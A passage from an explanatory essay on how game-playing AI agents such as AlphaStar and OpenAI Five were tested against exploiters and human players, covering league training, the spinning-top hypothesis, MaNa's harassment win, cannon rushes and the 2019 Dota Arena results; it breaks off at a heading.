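This is good evidence that the main agents' progress carried over to opponents outside the league. But the test was lenient, since a main agent could lose 49% of its games to a cannon rush and still pass. The held-out agents also followed plans that someone had picked in advance, while a main exploiter can adjust its plan over a million games until it finds what its target handles worst. So an agent could beat all 17 strategies and still have a weakness that a new exploiter would find.

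### How long an exploit lasted

The main agents practised against frozen exploiters so that no exploit would work for long. One DeepMind experiment suggests how well such practice works. To compare learning algorithms, Vinyals and colleagues trained an agent solely to beat a fixed mix of the first ten Protoss league exploiters. With the full algorithm, it won an average of 82% of its games. Later league exploiters, or main exploiters, may have been harder to beat. Still, the result fits the idea that exploiters have large weaknesses of their own, which a learning agent can find when the exploiter can't change.

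At each stage of training, DeepMind computed the league's Nash equilibrium, which is the mix of players that would be hardest for anyone in the league so far to exploit. Most of the weight went to recent players. For example, copy number 40 of one main agent entered the mix when the league created it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it. By then the league had saved about ten more copies of that main agent.

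An old exploiter that still beat the newest main agents should have kept a large share of this mix, like exploiter E in the five-player example near the start. The small weights on older players therefore suggest that most old exploits had stopped working, or at least that other recent players could beat the old exploiters that the main agents couldn't. But an exploiter might have won often for a day or two before the main agents recovered. Vinyals and colleagues don't report any individual exploiter's win rate before and after the main agents trained against it, so how long exploits usually lasted is unknown.

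Main agents also had to keep learning to recover from an exploiter, so any weaknesses left when training ended remained in the final versions. Vinyals and colleagues do not report training new exploiters against these versions, which would have been the most direct test of how exploitable they were.

It is also unclear how good the exploiters were by human standards, because DeepMind rated the imitation networks and the main agents on Battle.net but none of the exploiters. An exploiter with a low rating inside the league was weak compared with other AlphaStar agents, but it might have done quite well against people who had never seen its trick.

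### The spinning top

The main agents' recovery could be due to this particular training method or to something about games in general. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, by Czarnecki and others at DeepMind, argues for the general explanation.

The paper hypothesizes that a game's possible strategies, stacked from weakest to strongest, form the shape of a spinning top. The width at each height represents how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and widest around the middle, where there are many different ways to be mediocre. It narrows again towards the top because the best strategies have few weaknesses for a particular style to attack.

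The paper proves that enormous cycles of strategies exist. In the proof, each player uses its early moves to signal which strategy it is following, and the two players then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. If both players can send $n$ bits while either can still win, the table can contain any pattern of results among $2^n$ strategies, including a single cycle through all of them. A Go player can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, so Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota, a player can send 36,000 bits, at one bit per action and 60 actions per second.

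These strategies are useless for winning. The proof therefore supports only the wide middle of the spinning top. The narrow tip is a hypothesis based on AlphaStar's league results and experiments with eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3×3 board. For each board game, the researchers built about 1,000 players from search programs that looked different distances ahead, some of which were designed to lose.

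A method called Nash clustering sorted the players by strength. It first finds the equilibrium mix for all the players, and those with a positive probability in that mix form the top cluster. It then removes them, finds the equilibrium for the rest to get the second cluster, and repeats until no players are left. A large cluster means many styles that counter one another. In all eight board games, the clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. Games invented for theoretical study, such as Blotto, in which players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, did not show this pattern.

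Nash clustering measures strength differently from a rating. All five players in the earlier example, including E, belong to the top cluster because the equilibrium can include each of them. An exploiter that reliably beats the best player may therefore have very poor average results and still belong to the top cluster. The account allows for such exploiters but predicts that they will be few when the best player is very strong.

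The same picture explains why exploiters help in training. The paper proves that an agent which beats every member of a cluster must belong to a higher one. Self-play supplies only one style at a time, while exploiters add more of the styles an agent has to beat. In simulations on the board games, learning cycled endlessly when the group of training opponents was small, but above a certain group size it nearly always reached the best strategies. If the variety of styles shrinks at higher skill levels, agents should need fewer such opponents as they improve. Starting from human games would also help, because training would begin above the skill level where styles vary most.

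AlphaStar's league is weaker evidence for the spinning top than the board games are. The researchers warn that its players were a heavily skewed sample, and that their results describe the league rather than StarCraft itself. The earliest agents look very weak partly because every later agent trained to beat them. Cycles began to appear as exploiters joined. There were almost none among the main agents, similarly because each main agent trained to keep beating its own past versions.

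Later analyses of the league give mixed support for the spinning top. Marris and colleagues found the most cyclic behaviour among agents from the middle of training, which broadly supports it. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) found a strong correlation between a player's strength and the number of cycles it belonged to in the league, but not in the board game Hex. A top that widens and then narrows evenly should produce little overall correlation, so the league may cover mostly the widening or mostly the narrowing part, or have a somewhat different shape.

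If the spinning top hypothesis is right, exploiters of a very strong agent should be few and hard to find, and most should be strong players themselves. Strategies that beat the agent but lose to nearly everyone else should be especially rare. AlphaStar's main exploiters beat the main agents less often as training went on, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but the exploiters' fixed training time would also have produced a decline.

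The prediction applies only to agents near the top of all possible strategies, and a rating can't show whether an agent is that strong. AlphaStar could be better than 99.8% of ranked players and still be far enough below the top for simple counters to exist. The board-game experiments don't settle this either, because none of their players had trained to beat a particular target. The researchers suspected that learning algorithms might be more prone to cycles than people are, and gave AlphaStar's exploiters and the tricks human players found against OpenAI Five as examples.

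## AlphaStar's losses to human players

Human players had far less practice against AlphaStar than its exploiters did. DeepMind tested AlphaStar against two professionals in December 2018 and January 2019, then tested a later version against players on Battle.net.

### Ten wins against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0 on 12 December 2018. Wünsch is a professional Zerg player, but he played Protoss because this early AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. He had practised with about a hundred games and described his Protoss as "not pro level", according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019). A week later, newer agents beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, 5–0. DeepMind counted Komincz, a Protoss specialist, among the ten strongest Protoss players. DeepMind kept both results secret until a livestream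 on 24 January 2019.

The professionals met a different agent in every game, drawn from the league's equilibrium mix. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* describes one agent that massed Disruptors and others that massed Stalkers that could teleport short distances. Any weakness MaNa found in one game would help him in the next only if the next agent shared it. The ten wins are therefore good evidence that the agents were strong, but weak evidence that any single agent was hard to exploit.

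Critics argued that the agents had won through speed rather than good decisions. They could take in everything visible on the map at once, while a human sees one screenful. They averaged fewer actions per minute than MaNa, 277 against 390, but many of a professional's actions are redundant clicks. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, measured speed over five-second stretches. AlphaStar had a burst of nearly 500 actions per minute or more in every game it won against MaNa. In 15 games between human professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of anyone exceeding about 450 in combat. DeepMind had concluded that better decisions explained the wins. If Korzekwa is right that speed mattered a lot, the agents could have been stronger than MaNa overall despite having worse judgement, a weakness he could exploit.

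### How MaNa won the live game

After the recorded matches, MaNa won one more game, played live against a new agent that had to move a camera around the map as a human does.

In *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, published in The Escapist, Shamus Young describes how MaNa beat AlphaStar. AlphaStar had built a large army, mostly Stalkers, and sent it to attack MaNa's base. MaNa flew two units into AlphaStar's base in a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and began doing minor damage. AlphaStar brought its entire army back, and MaNa flew the two units out of reach as soon as the army arrived. Each time the army set off again, MaNa returned and the army turned back. This continued until he had an army large enough to win, including Immortals, which are effective against Stalkers.

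This is a standard StarCraft tactic called harassment. Young writes that the agent could have left a few units at home, built defensive towers, or built one or two flying units to shoot the transport down. Young adds that it could also have ignored the raid and attacked MaNa, since two units could not have done fatal damage in time. The agent did chase the transport with Oracles, but they cannot shoot at flying units.

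One of MaNa's Observers, which are invisible scouts, was also following AlphaStar's army. The commentator Artosis pointed this out during the game and said that AlphaStar either had not detected the Observer or was ignoring it.

A human would probably have noticed the pattern after the second or third raid. AlphaStar's network had a memory of the game so far, so it could in principle have changed its response, but only if training had taught it to react to such a pattern. DeepMind had frozen the network's weights, so the agent could not learn during the game.

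In the game it lost, the agent faced much the same problem several times and made the same mistake each time. This repetition is better evidence of a weakness than the result itself. One human win in eleven games would normally be weak evidence, because even a player who is likely to lose wins sometimes.

### The camera and the exploit

The agent that lost was a new one that had a camera and had trained for only seven days. Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps mattered more than any weakness the December agents might have shared. The camera agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces, as one would expect of a player who can look at only one place at a time. Training time also made a large difference, since the agents that beat TLO, which had trained for about a week, lost 94% of their games against the longer-trained agents that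 beat MaNa.

That comparison may be unfair to the camera agent. The agents that faced TLO had trained while the league was still developing, whereas the camera agent trained against a league that was already strong. DeepMind also trained a new agent without a camera at the same time, and after seven days both had passed 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, with the camera agent only slightly behind. But the camera did lower performance in a later test by Vinyals and colleagues, in which networks that only imitated humans beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one.

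But an agent with a high internal rating could still be weak against harassment. The rating came from games against other agents, and if none of them raided in this way, the weakness would not have lowered it. Korzekwa makes a similar point about the December agents, which may or may not have faced such raids in training.

Details of the game suggest that the camera was at most part of the problem. AlphaStar detected the raids, since it returned to its base for every one, but it misjudged how large a response they needed. The camera could explain why it didn't divide its army, since controlling two groups takes more camera movements. It doesn't explain well why AlphaStar never built anything that could shoot down the transport. DeepMind could have tested the camera's effect by having MaNa try the same raids against one of the December agents, but it did not report such a game.

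MaNa's win was an upset if DeepMind's leaderboard was accurate, since it rated the camera agent well above him. But the agent's rating of 7,000 may have been too high. The agent had never played a series against people, and DeepMind's later agents, which had far more training and slightly different restrictions, rated no higher than 6,275 on Battle.net.

### The Battle.net test

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on Battle.net's European server. Most players opted in to matches against it, and it could face only those who did. Its accounts were anonymous, so opponents did not know when they were facing an AI. It used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who advised DeepMind on these limits and became a co-author of its paper, thought they made the games fair.

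Vinyals and colleagues tested three versions for each race.

| Version | Training | Games per race | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | 3,699 on average (top 16%) |
| Mid | 27 days in the league | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835 (top 0.15% on average) |

The percentages refer to about 90,000 ranked players in Europe. Blizzard had changed the maps a few weeks before the test. Of the seven maps, DeepMind used the four that AlphaStar had trained on. Human players could also exclude some maps.

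After 50 games, players had worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's, and DeepMind ended the midpoint test while the ratings were still rising. For the final version, it spread the games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to spot. It started these accounts at ratings close to the midpoint version's and calculated the final ratings from the results with Blizzard's formula. To check the method, DeepMind applied it to TLO's latest 200 games and got a rating of 6,334, almost exactly his average on Battle.net.

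Players had recognized AlphaStar by its habits. Korzekwa describes a game in which the Dutch streamer Lowko beat an opponent who flew workers into his base to fight and lifted buildings into the air when the game was clearly lost. The replay showed that the opponent never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts for selecting sets of units that nearly every good player relies on. Other suspected AlphaStar accounts walled themselves into their own bases, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks, or stuck with a failing plan. Korzekwa saw a resemblance to the mistake MaNa had exploited.

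Lowko may have beaten a weak version of AlphaStar. Nobody outside DeepMind knew which version was playing on an account, and the supervised Terran agent was rated only 3,947. Lowko played in the Master league, the top 2% of players, and a Master player should beat that agent easily.

### Why blind games miss exploits

The blind conditions were better suited to testing AlphaStar's strength than its exploitability, as Vinyals and colleagues recognized. A player who doesn't know that the opponent is AlphaStar will choose a strategy that works against people in general. If that strategy exposes a weakness, the player can't arrange a rematch to try it again.

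Suppose AlphaStar wins 60% of its games against ordinary play but only 20% against some unusual attack, and that one opponent in twenty tries this attack. Its overall win rate is then 58%. By Blizzard's formula, the weakness lowers its rating by about 30 MMR points. The uncertainty from playing only 30 games is about 130 points, so the drop would be too small to detect. There would be about a one-in-five chance that nobody tried the attack in 30 games. Yet anyone who knew about the weakness and could pick AlphaStar as an opponent would win 80% of the time.

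DeepMind stopped the midpoint test when players identified the accounts. This protected its estimate of AlphaStar's strength, but it came just as players were becoming able to exploit the agent deliberately.

### Cannon rushes and scouting

DeepMind released the replays of AlphaStar's Battle.net games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by researchers at Tencent, reports that Grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar in some of these games with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush.

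In a cannon rush, a Protoss player sends a worker to the enemy's base at the start of the game and builds a Pylon, which supplies power, where the enemy is unlikely to look. The worker then builds Photon Cannons beside it. The cannons can't move, but each finished one protects the next, so the player can keep building them closer until they are shooting at the enemy's workers and main buildings. Neither side has much of an army yet. The defender is in serious trouble if they don't notice the rush until the cannons open fire, but if they spot the first Pylon, they can attack it with workers before any cannon is ready. The attacker is then well behind, having spent most of their early money on the rush.

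The success of a cannon rush therefore depends heavily on whether the defender scouts. Huang and colleagues observed that AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively and knew little about what its opponent was doing, which they believe made it fragile against cannon rushes in Protoss-versus-Protoss games. Their diagnosis fits how the strategy works, but it rests on watching replays, and they do not say how many games they examined or how often AlphaStar scouted. They were also presenting their own system, ROA-Star, which included a reward for scouting that was meant to fix the problem.

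This weakness is surprising because AlphaStar's designers already knew about cannon rushes. An agent that DeepMind showed in November 2018 could defend against them, according to Blizzard's *Watch the DeepMind – StarCraft II Demonstration VoD*. DeepMind's rather lenient robustness test also included a cannon rush among its 17 held-out strategies.

The training method may explain this. As main agents learned to beat the rushes in the league, prioritized fictitious self-play would have given them fewer games against such opponents. A Grandmaster's rush may also have been better hidden or better timed than any they had practised against. AlphaStar also earned no reward for scouting itself. Scouting was useful only if it helped win games, and it takes a worker away from gathering resources. AlphaStar therefore had little reason to scout if it could handle most league opponents without doing so.

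### Were the winners weaker players?

AlphaStar probably lost few games to cannon rushes. Huang and colleagues report that it won 11 and lost 3 Protoss-against-Protoss games with amateurs, meaning its Battle.net opponents. If that covers all such games by the final version, at most three were lost to a cannon rush, although other versions and races may have lost to one too. Fourteen games are too few to estimate the loss rate precisely, since 3 losses are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 5% to 51%.

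The players who beat AlphaStar were not obviously weaker than it. AlphaStar's ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the division for the top 200 players in a region, but some Grandmasters were better. TLO's rating of 6,334 would give him a 54% chance of beating the final Protoss agent, a 69% chance against the Terran agent and an 81% chance against the Zerg agent.

Lower-rated players win some games even when their opponent has no special weakness. Vinyals and colleagues found that the final version's win rates closely matched the predictions of Blizzard's formula, as did those of human players rated above 6,000. So there was no sign that weaker players beat AlphaStar unusually often, though an occasional successful trick would have been hard to detect in 90 games.

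The professionals who knew AlphaStar best still thought it had weaknesses. TLO said the camera version didn't always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once, and MaNa told DeepMind in October 2019 that he could still spot flaws as a professional. Both remarks are impressions rather than measurements. To show that the cannon rush was a true exploit, a player would have to do much better with it than with ordinary play over a series of games against the same frozen agent. The Battle.net test gave nobody the chance to play such a series.

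## OpenAI's Dota 2 bots before open public play

People who played OpenAI's Dota 2 bots knew they were facing a machine, and some could try repeatedly to beat it. OpenAI used self-play and randomly varied training games to prepare its bots for unfamiliar opponents, without exploiter agents like those in AlphaStar's league.

### One agent and its past versions

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older versions to prevent "strategy collapse", the forgetting that plain self-play can cause (OpenAI, *OpenAI Five*, 2018).

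The training program saved a copy of the agent every ten iterations, or roughly every ten minutes. Each copy $i$ had a score $q_i$, and the program picked it as an opponent with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. When the current agent beat copy $i$, the program lowered that copy's score:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i-\frac{0.01}{N\,p_i},$$

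where $N$ is the number of copies. If the old copy won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for the program picking some copies more often than others, so on average each score falls in proportion to the agent's win rate against that copy. Suppose the agent beats one copy 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and both start with equal scores. After an average of 500 games per copy in the pool, their scores will have fallen by about 4.5 and 2.5. The program will then pick the harder opponent about seven times as often.

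This resembles AlphaStar's prioritized fictitious self-play. At one copy every ten iterations, the pool would have reached about 22,000 copies by April 2019, compared with almost 900 players in AlphaStar's league. But every copy came from a single agent that had trained only against itself, so the pool lacked the variety that exploiters added to the league.

OpenAI's main protection against unfamiliar play was randomization. Its first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but struggled against people. After OpenAI began varying the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, the agent started beating people. When a tester later found a way to beat the one-on-one bot consistently, OpenAI increased the randomization and the tester began to lose. The bot was also improving in other ways, so these episodes don't show how much of the gain came from randomization.

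For OpenAI Five, the program also chose each team's heroes at random and altered the items they bought. It varied the health of Roshan, a powerful monster, because the agents would otherwise have learned to avoid it before they were strong enough to kill it. Another rule assigned heroes to random parts of the map and penalized them for leaving. Berner and colleagues later tested that rule separately and found little benefit.

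Randomization puts an agent in unusual situations, but the opponent in those situations is still a version of the same agent. Randomization is therefore a poor substitute for an exploiter when exposing a weakness requires a long, deliberate plan.

### A smaller version of Dota

OpenAI Five never played the full game, because it supported only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. OpenAI had trained it with as many as 25, but its play with the added heroes was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time for the April 2019 match. Two teams can choose their heroes in about 4.9 million ways from a pool of 17, compared with about 22 quadrillion from all 117. The small pool protected the bots from most of the unusual line-ups that a human team might have prepared.

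OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, including those that create illusions (fake copies of a hero). Berner and colleagues give technical complexity as the reason. One of the professionals who played the bots in 2018 thought the ban had helped the bots, because they never had to tell real enemies from copies.

The bots followed hand-written rules for some decisions that human players make themselves: which items to buy, the order in which to improve heroes' abilities, which items to keep ready for use, and how to control the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. In matches, the bots bought the same items for a given hero every time, so an opponent who had seen a few games could predict their purchases.

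### The 2017 bot and the crowd

OpenAI's first Dota bot played one-on-one games in which both players used the hero Shadow Fiend. A player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying their first tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results against professionals during the week of The International, Dota's world championship.

| Date in August 2017 | Opponent | Bot's wins–losses |
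|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz | 3–0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10 | Sumail | 6–0 |
| 10 | Sumail, against the previous day's bot | 1–2 |
| 11 | Dendi | 2–0 |

Blitz, Pajkatt and CC&C expected Sumail, the top one-against-one player, to work out how to beat the bot. Sumail lost six games in a row and then called it unbeatable.

Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. He baited the bot into a fight that it would normally have won, then healed himself and won. The bot was usually good at judging such fights, but it had never played an opponent with an early wand, even in self-play. OpenAI added this choice of items to the bot's training.

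OpenAI then let visitors to the tournament play the bot, and they played over 1,000 games. Valve offered a decorative costume for Shadow Fiend to anyone who won, and Dot Esports reports that non-professionals had claimed all 50 costumes by the end of the day. If each costume was awarded for one win, people won at least 50 games, or about one in twenty. The total could be higher, because OpenAI did not publish it and people may have kept winning after the costumes ran out.

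OpenAI sorted the successful tactics into three types:

- **Creep pulling.** Creeps are the computer-controlled soldiers that march along fixed paths towards each base. A player could get the bot's creeps to chase them just as they appeared, and repeat this until dozens were following the player around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Early speed.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then needed only one more.
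- **Early spells.** Several very good players killed the bot at the lowest level by landing three to five of Shadow Fiend's damage spells in quick succession.

The early spells required great skill, so those wins may not show how weaker players would fare. Creep pulling is much closer to a true exploit. It avoids the fighting at which the bot excelled, and a player who knew the trick could use it again on the same frozen opponent. One winner told other players that the general plan was to take the first tower, according to htxt.co.za (2017). At least one odd idea failed, as the bot beat a player who tried to distract it with couriers.

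OpenAI gave no success rate for any of the tactics, so it is unclear how reliable they were. But a thousand games by people willing to try anything were a much better way to find weaknesses than the 30 games the professionals in the table played between them.

### Two wins and a bad line-up

OpenAI Five played its first major public match on 5 August 2018, against Blitz, Cap, Fogged, Merlini and MoonMeander. All five humans ranked in the top 0.05% of players, and four were current or former professionals. The match used a pool of 18 heroes. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas ordinary Dota then gave each team one courier that enemies could kill. The extra couriers kept delivering healing items, so the bots could attack almost without pause.

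The bots won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. For the third, OpenAI let the audience choose the bots' heroes, and the audience deliberately chose a bad lineup. *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a post by OpenAI (2018), reports that the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. The estimate rose to 17% at one point, but the bots lost after almost 36 minutes.

The bots lost this game because their line-up put them at a disadvantage, and the human team needed no special trick to win. The network had learned to estimate its chances from games between versions of itself, so its 2.9% estimate was roughly how often it would win with this line-up against an equally good opponent. Some of the disadvantage may have come from the bots' own difficulty with particular heroes, since the estimate reflects how well they played them.

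The two games that the bots won gave better clues about their weaknesses. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018) describes several times when human players became invisible and escaped with little resistance. The bots also placed wards, which let a team see part of the map, where they were of little use. Some wards reveal invisible enemies, so the two problems are related. OpenAI had banned both wards and invisibility items in the version it announced in June and lifted the bans for this match, so the bots had little time to learn about either. OpenAI's staff knew about the weakness and were working on it.

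In another incident, a human used Fissure, a spell that raises a temporary wall, to block a bot's path, and the bot stood still until it died.

### Losses at The International

Four days later, the bots played three private games against Team Secret, a professional team. The bots won the first in 17 minutes and lost the next two. Team Secret may have learned something from the first game, although three games are too few to be sure.

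The bots lost twice more at The International, on 22 and 23 August. paiN Gaming, one of the world's top 18 teams, beat them in about 51 minutes, and a group of Chinese star players beat them in 45. A third party had set the line-ups, so the bots could not use their skill at choosing heroes. OpenAI had also switched to a single, vulnerable courier only six days before. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the courier change did not cause the losses and attributes them partly to too little training. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told The Outline, in *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, that the team had estimated a 30–40% chance of winning.

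The bots fought well but used the map badly. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) notes that they reacted extremely quickly when an invisible enemy appeared and attacked, and usually matched the humans in kills. The bots rarely matched the humans in gold, which also comes from destroying buildings and killing neutral monsters. Mike Cook, a games researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Pro gamers defeat Elon Musk's AI bots in Dota 2* (2018), thought the bots were very good from moment to moment but bad at larger decisions. Both human teams also spent some time trapping bots where they couldn't escape.

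The opponents were among the best players in the world, so these results were not upsets by weaker players. They won long games in which the bots' estimated chances of winning had stayed good for the first 20 to 35 minutes.

Brockman warned against reading too much into the bots' strange behaviour. An early tester had blamed the one-against-one bot's defeats on its odd habits, but it later began to beat him every time while keeping them. Brockman argued that training would have removed the habits if they had mattered. But self-play removes a bad habit only if some version of the agent learns to punish it. Berner and colleagues report that their agent had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, which made the hero who uses it less successful in training games. In self-play, an agent that uses Fissure badly also gets little practice against skilled use of it.

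### The match against OG

OpenAI spent most of the following eight months training the same agent for longer. The matches that Berner and colleagues list show how much it improved.

| Date | Opponent | Bots' wins–losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Blitz and others | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese stars | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 |
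| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 |

OpenAI Five defeated OG, the reigning world champions. In *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions*, OpenAI (2019) attributes the bot's improvement since The International to eight times as much training computation. The new version beat the August 2018 version in 99.9% of games, although the games used a newer release of Dota that only the new version had trained on.

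OG chose a line-up for the first game to exploit the bots' supposed trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. It included Riki, a hero who can turn invisible. About five minutes in, OG killed three of the bots' heroes in close succession, and the network's estimate of its chances of winning dropped. At 18 minutes the bots killed three of OG's heroes, and the estimate rose to 95%. The bots won that game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

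After the match, the OG player Johan Sundstein, known as N0tail, said that OG would certainly win at least one game out of five, and would win more often if they played ten. Irpan (2019), in *OpenAI Finals*, guessed that someone would find a strategy different enough from anything in the bots' training, as the crowd had in 2017. He cautioned, however, that the crowd had faced an older bot. OpenAI opened the system to the public five days after the match.

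### Rerun, a cheaper and stronger agent

During the ten months of training, OpenAI changed the game rules, the network and its inputs without starting again. It used a method it called surgery, which adapted the old network to each new design and was meant to preserve its skill. To find out how surgery had helped or hurt training, OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch between May and July 2019, using the final rules and network throughout. Rerun took less compute than OpenAI Five and beat its final version in over 98% of games.

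Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. OpenAI Five had used about 820 by the time OpenAI switched it off. Berner and colleagues believe that Rerun would have kept improving with more training.

Rerun was not trained as an exploiter, even though it beat OpenAI Five almost every time with a fifth of the resources. It used the same training method as OpenAI Five and, unlike AlphaStar's main exploiters, never trained against the opponent it beat, so it had no incentive to learn a trick that worked only on that opponent.

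OpenAI also rated its agents by playing them against 83 reference agents, which ranged from random play to the version that beat OG. That version had a TrueSkill rating of 254. Rerun had reached 258 after 42 days and trained for about two more weeks, so by this measure it was the stronger player overall.

Rerun played better than OpenAI Five with less training computation, partly because OpenAI Five had spent much of its computation learning older versions of the game with earlier, sometimes smaller networks. Surgery also seems to have left it at a lower peak. One member of the team found by accident that setting 128 of its network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version, an improvement that months of training had not produced. Rerun needed less computation partly because OpenAI had already done the work of finding out which designs and settings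 worked.

But most of the reference agents were past versions of OpenAI Five, so a weakness common to all of them could have raised both Rerun's rating and its win rate against the final version. Games against strong human teams would have tested Rerun's strength more independently, but Berner and colleagues report none.

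## The human teams that beat OpenAI Five in its public arena

OpenAI Five Arena opened on the evening of 18 April 2019 and closed at midnight on 21 April. Anyone with an account on Steam, Valve's games service, could ask for a match against the bots, and a team that lost could ask for another. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents in its blind test on Battle.net, everyone knew they were playing a machine. OpenAI had announced the event as a test of whether OpenAI Five was exploitable or could "otherwise be reliably beaten", and said it did not know the answer. Berner and colleagues also say the aim was to find out whether creative play, or play unlike anything in training, could beat the bots consistently.

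The bots did not learn while the arena was open. OpenAI's staff answered questions during the event in a Reddit thread started by team member nadipity. David Farhi explained that people were playing a frozen copy exported from training a few days earlier. The agent was still training, but Farhi thought a newer copy would differ too little to justify the technical risk of switching. OpenAI did not train the agent on the human games either. Farhi said millions of games between bots would have drowned them out.

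A trick that beat the frozen copy would therefore keep working, and people could get better at it from one game to the next. They also shared what they found in Reddit threads and on Discord servers devoted to beating the bots, according to ONE Esports. People in the OpenAI thread were already discussing two suspected weaknesses. One was split-pushing, which means attacking buildings in one part of the map while the enemy is busy in another. The other was Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone inside an area. The bots' software did not give them the spell's location, so they walked into it and left only after taking damage.

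### Forty-two losses in 7,257 games

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five, and that 29 of those teams won at least once, for a total of 42 wins. OpenAI Five won the other 99.4% of games. These figures exclude a separate mode in which people played on the same side as the bots.

Human players abandoned 3,140 games against OpenAI Five, some of them right after choosing heroes, when they thought the bots had the better line-up. OpenAI Five never abandoned a game, so Berner and colleagues counted all of these as wins for the bots, though they say a small number probably ended for technical or personal reasons.

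| Games counted | Games | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 7,257 | 42 | 0.58% |
| Without abandoned games | 4,117 | 42 | 1.02% |
| Without the ten-win team's streak | 7,247 | 32 | 0.44% |
| Without either | 4,107 | 32 | 0.78% |

If everyone had played to the end, the human win rate would probably have fallen between the first two figures. People might have won a few of the games they gave up, but presumably fewer than one in a hundred, since they mostly gave up when they were losing.

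The first human win took 459 games and a little over six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which ONE Esports says won in 45 minutes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that only three teams had beaten the bots after the first 1,000 games.

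This slow start is weak evidence that people got better at beating the bots as the event went on. If humans had the same 0.58% chance of winning every game, there would still be a 7% chance that they won none of the first 459. If the 42 wins were scattered at random over the whole event, three or fewer would fall in the first 1,000 games about 15% of the time. Better teams may also have turned up later.

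Press reports disagree about how many teams won and how often. Humans won 42 games in total. WIN.gg counts 42 winning teams but also reports that at least one team won more than once, and both can't be true. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. With 29 winning teams, that would take at least 10 + 9 + 25 = 44 wins. GamesBeat reports that four teams won two in a row, three won three and one won ten. Even if these groups overlap as much as possible, 29 winning teams would need at least 43 wins.

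According to the totals from Berner and colleagues, if one team won ten games, the other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins. Each of those 28 won at least once, which leaves only four additional wins among them. So at least 24 of the 29 winning teams won exactly one game, and at most five won more than one.

### Who the winners were

The people who beat the bots were very good at Dota. GamesBeat counted 115 of them, with an average solo matchmaking rating of 6,500, and reported that 63% held the game's highest rank, Immortal. OpenAI put a rating of about 5,000 at the 95th percentile of players.

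Twenty-nine teams of five would need 145 players, so the figure of 115 suggests that some people played for more than one winning team. If they did, there were fewer independent successes than the number of teams implies. The figure might instead leave out players whose ratings were unavailable.

Before the event, Irpan predicted that the number of challengers would matter more than their skill. His joking example was a million teams rated 3,000. The winners' average rating was more than twice that. In 2017, by contrast, many of the people who beat the one-on-one bot were not professionals.

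The winning teams may also have been unusually persistent. The average team played the bots only 2.3 times. GamesBeat gives teams with at least one win a combined win rate of 24%. If that means total wins divided by total games, those 29 teams played about 175 games, or about six each, and lost about 133 of them. Extra games give a team more chances to win by luck as well as more practice, so this doesn't prove that practice helped. The winning teams still lost most of their games, so a single win was no sign that a team could beat the bots reliably.

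### How one team won ten in a row

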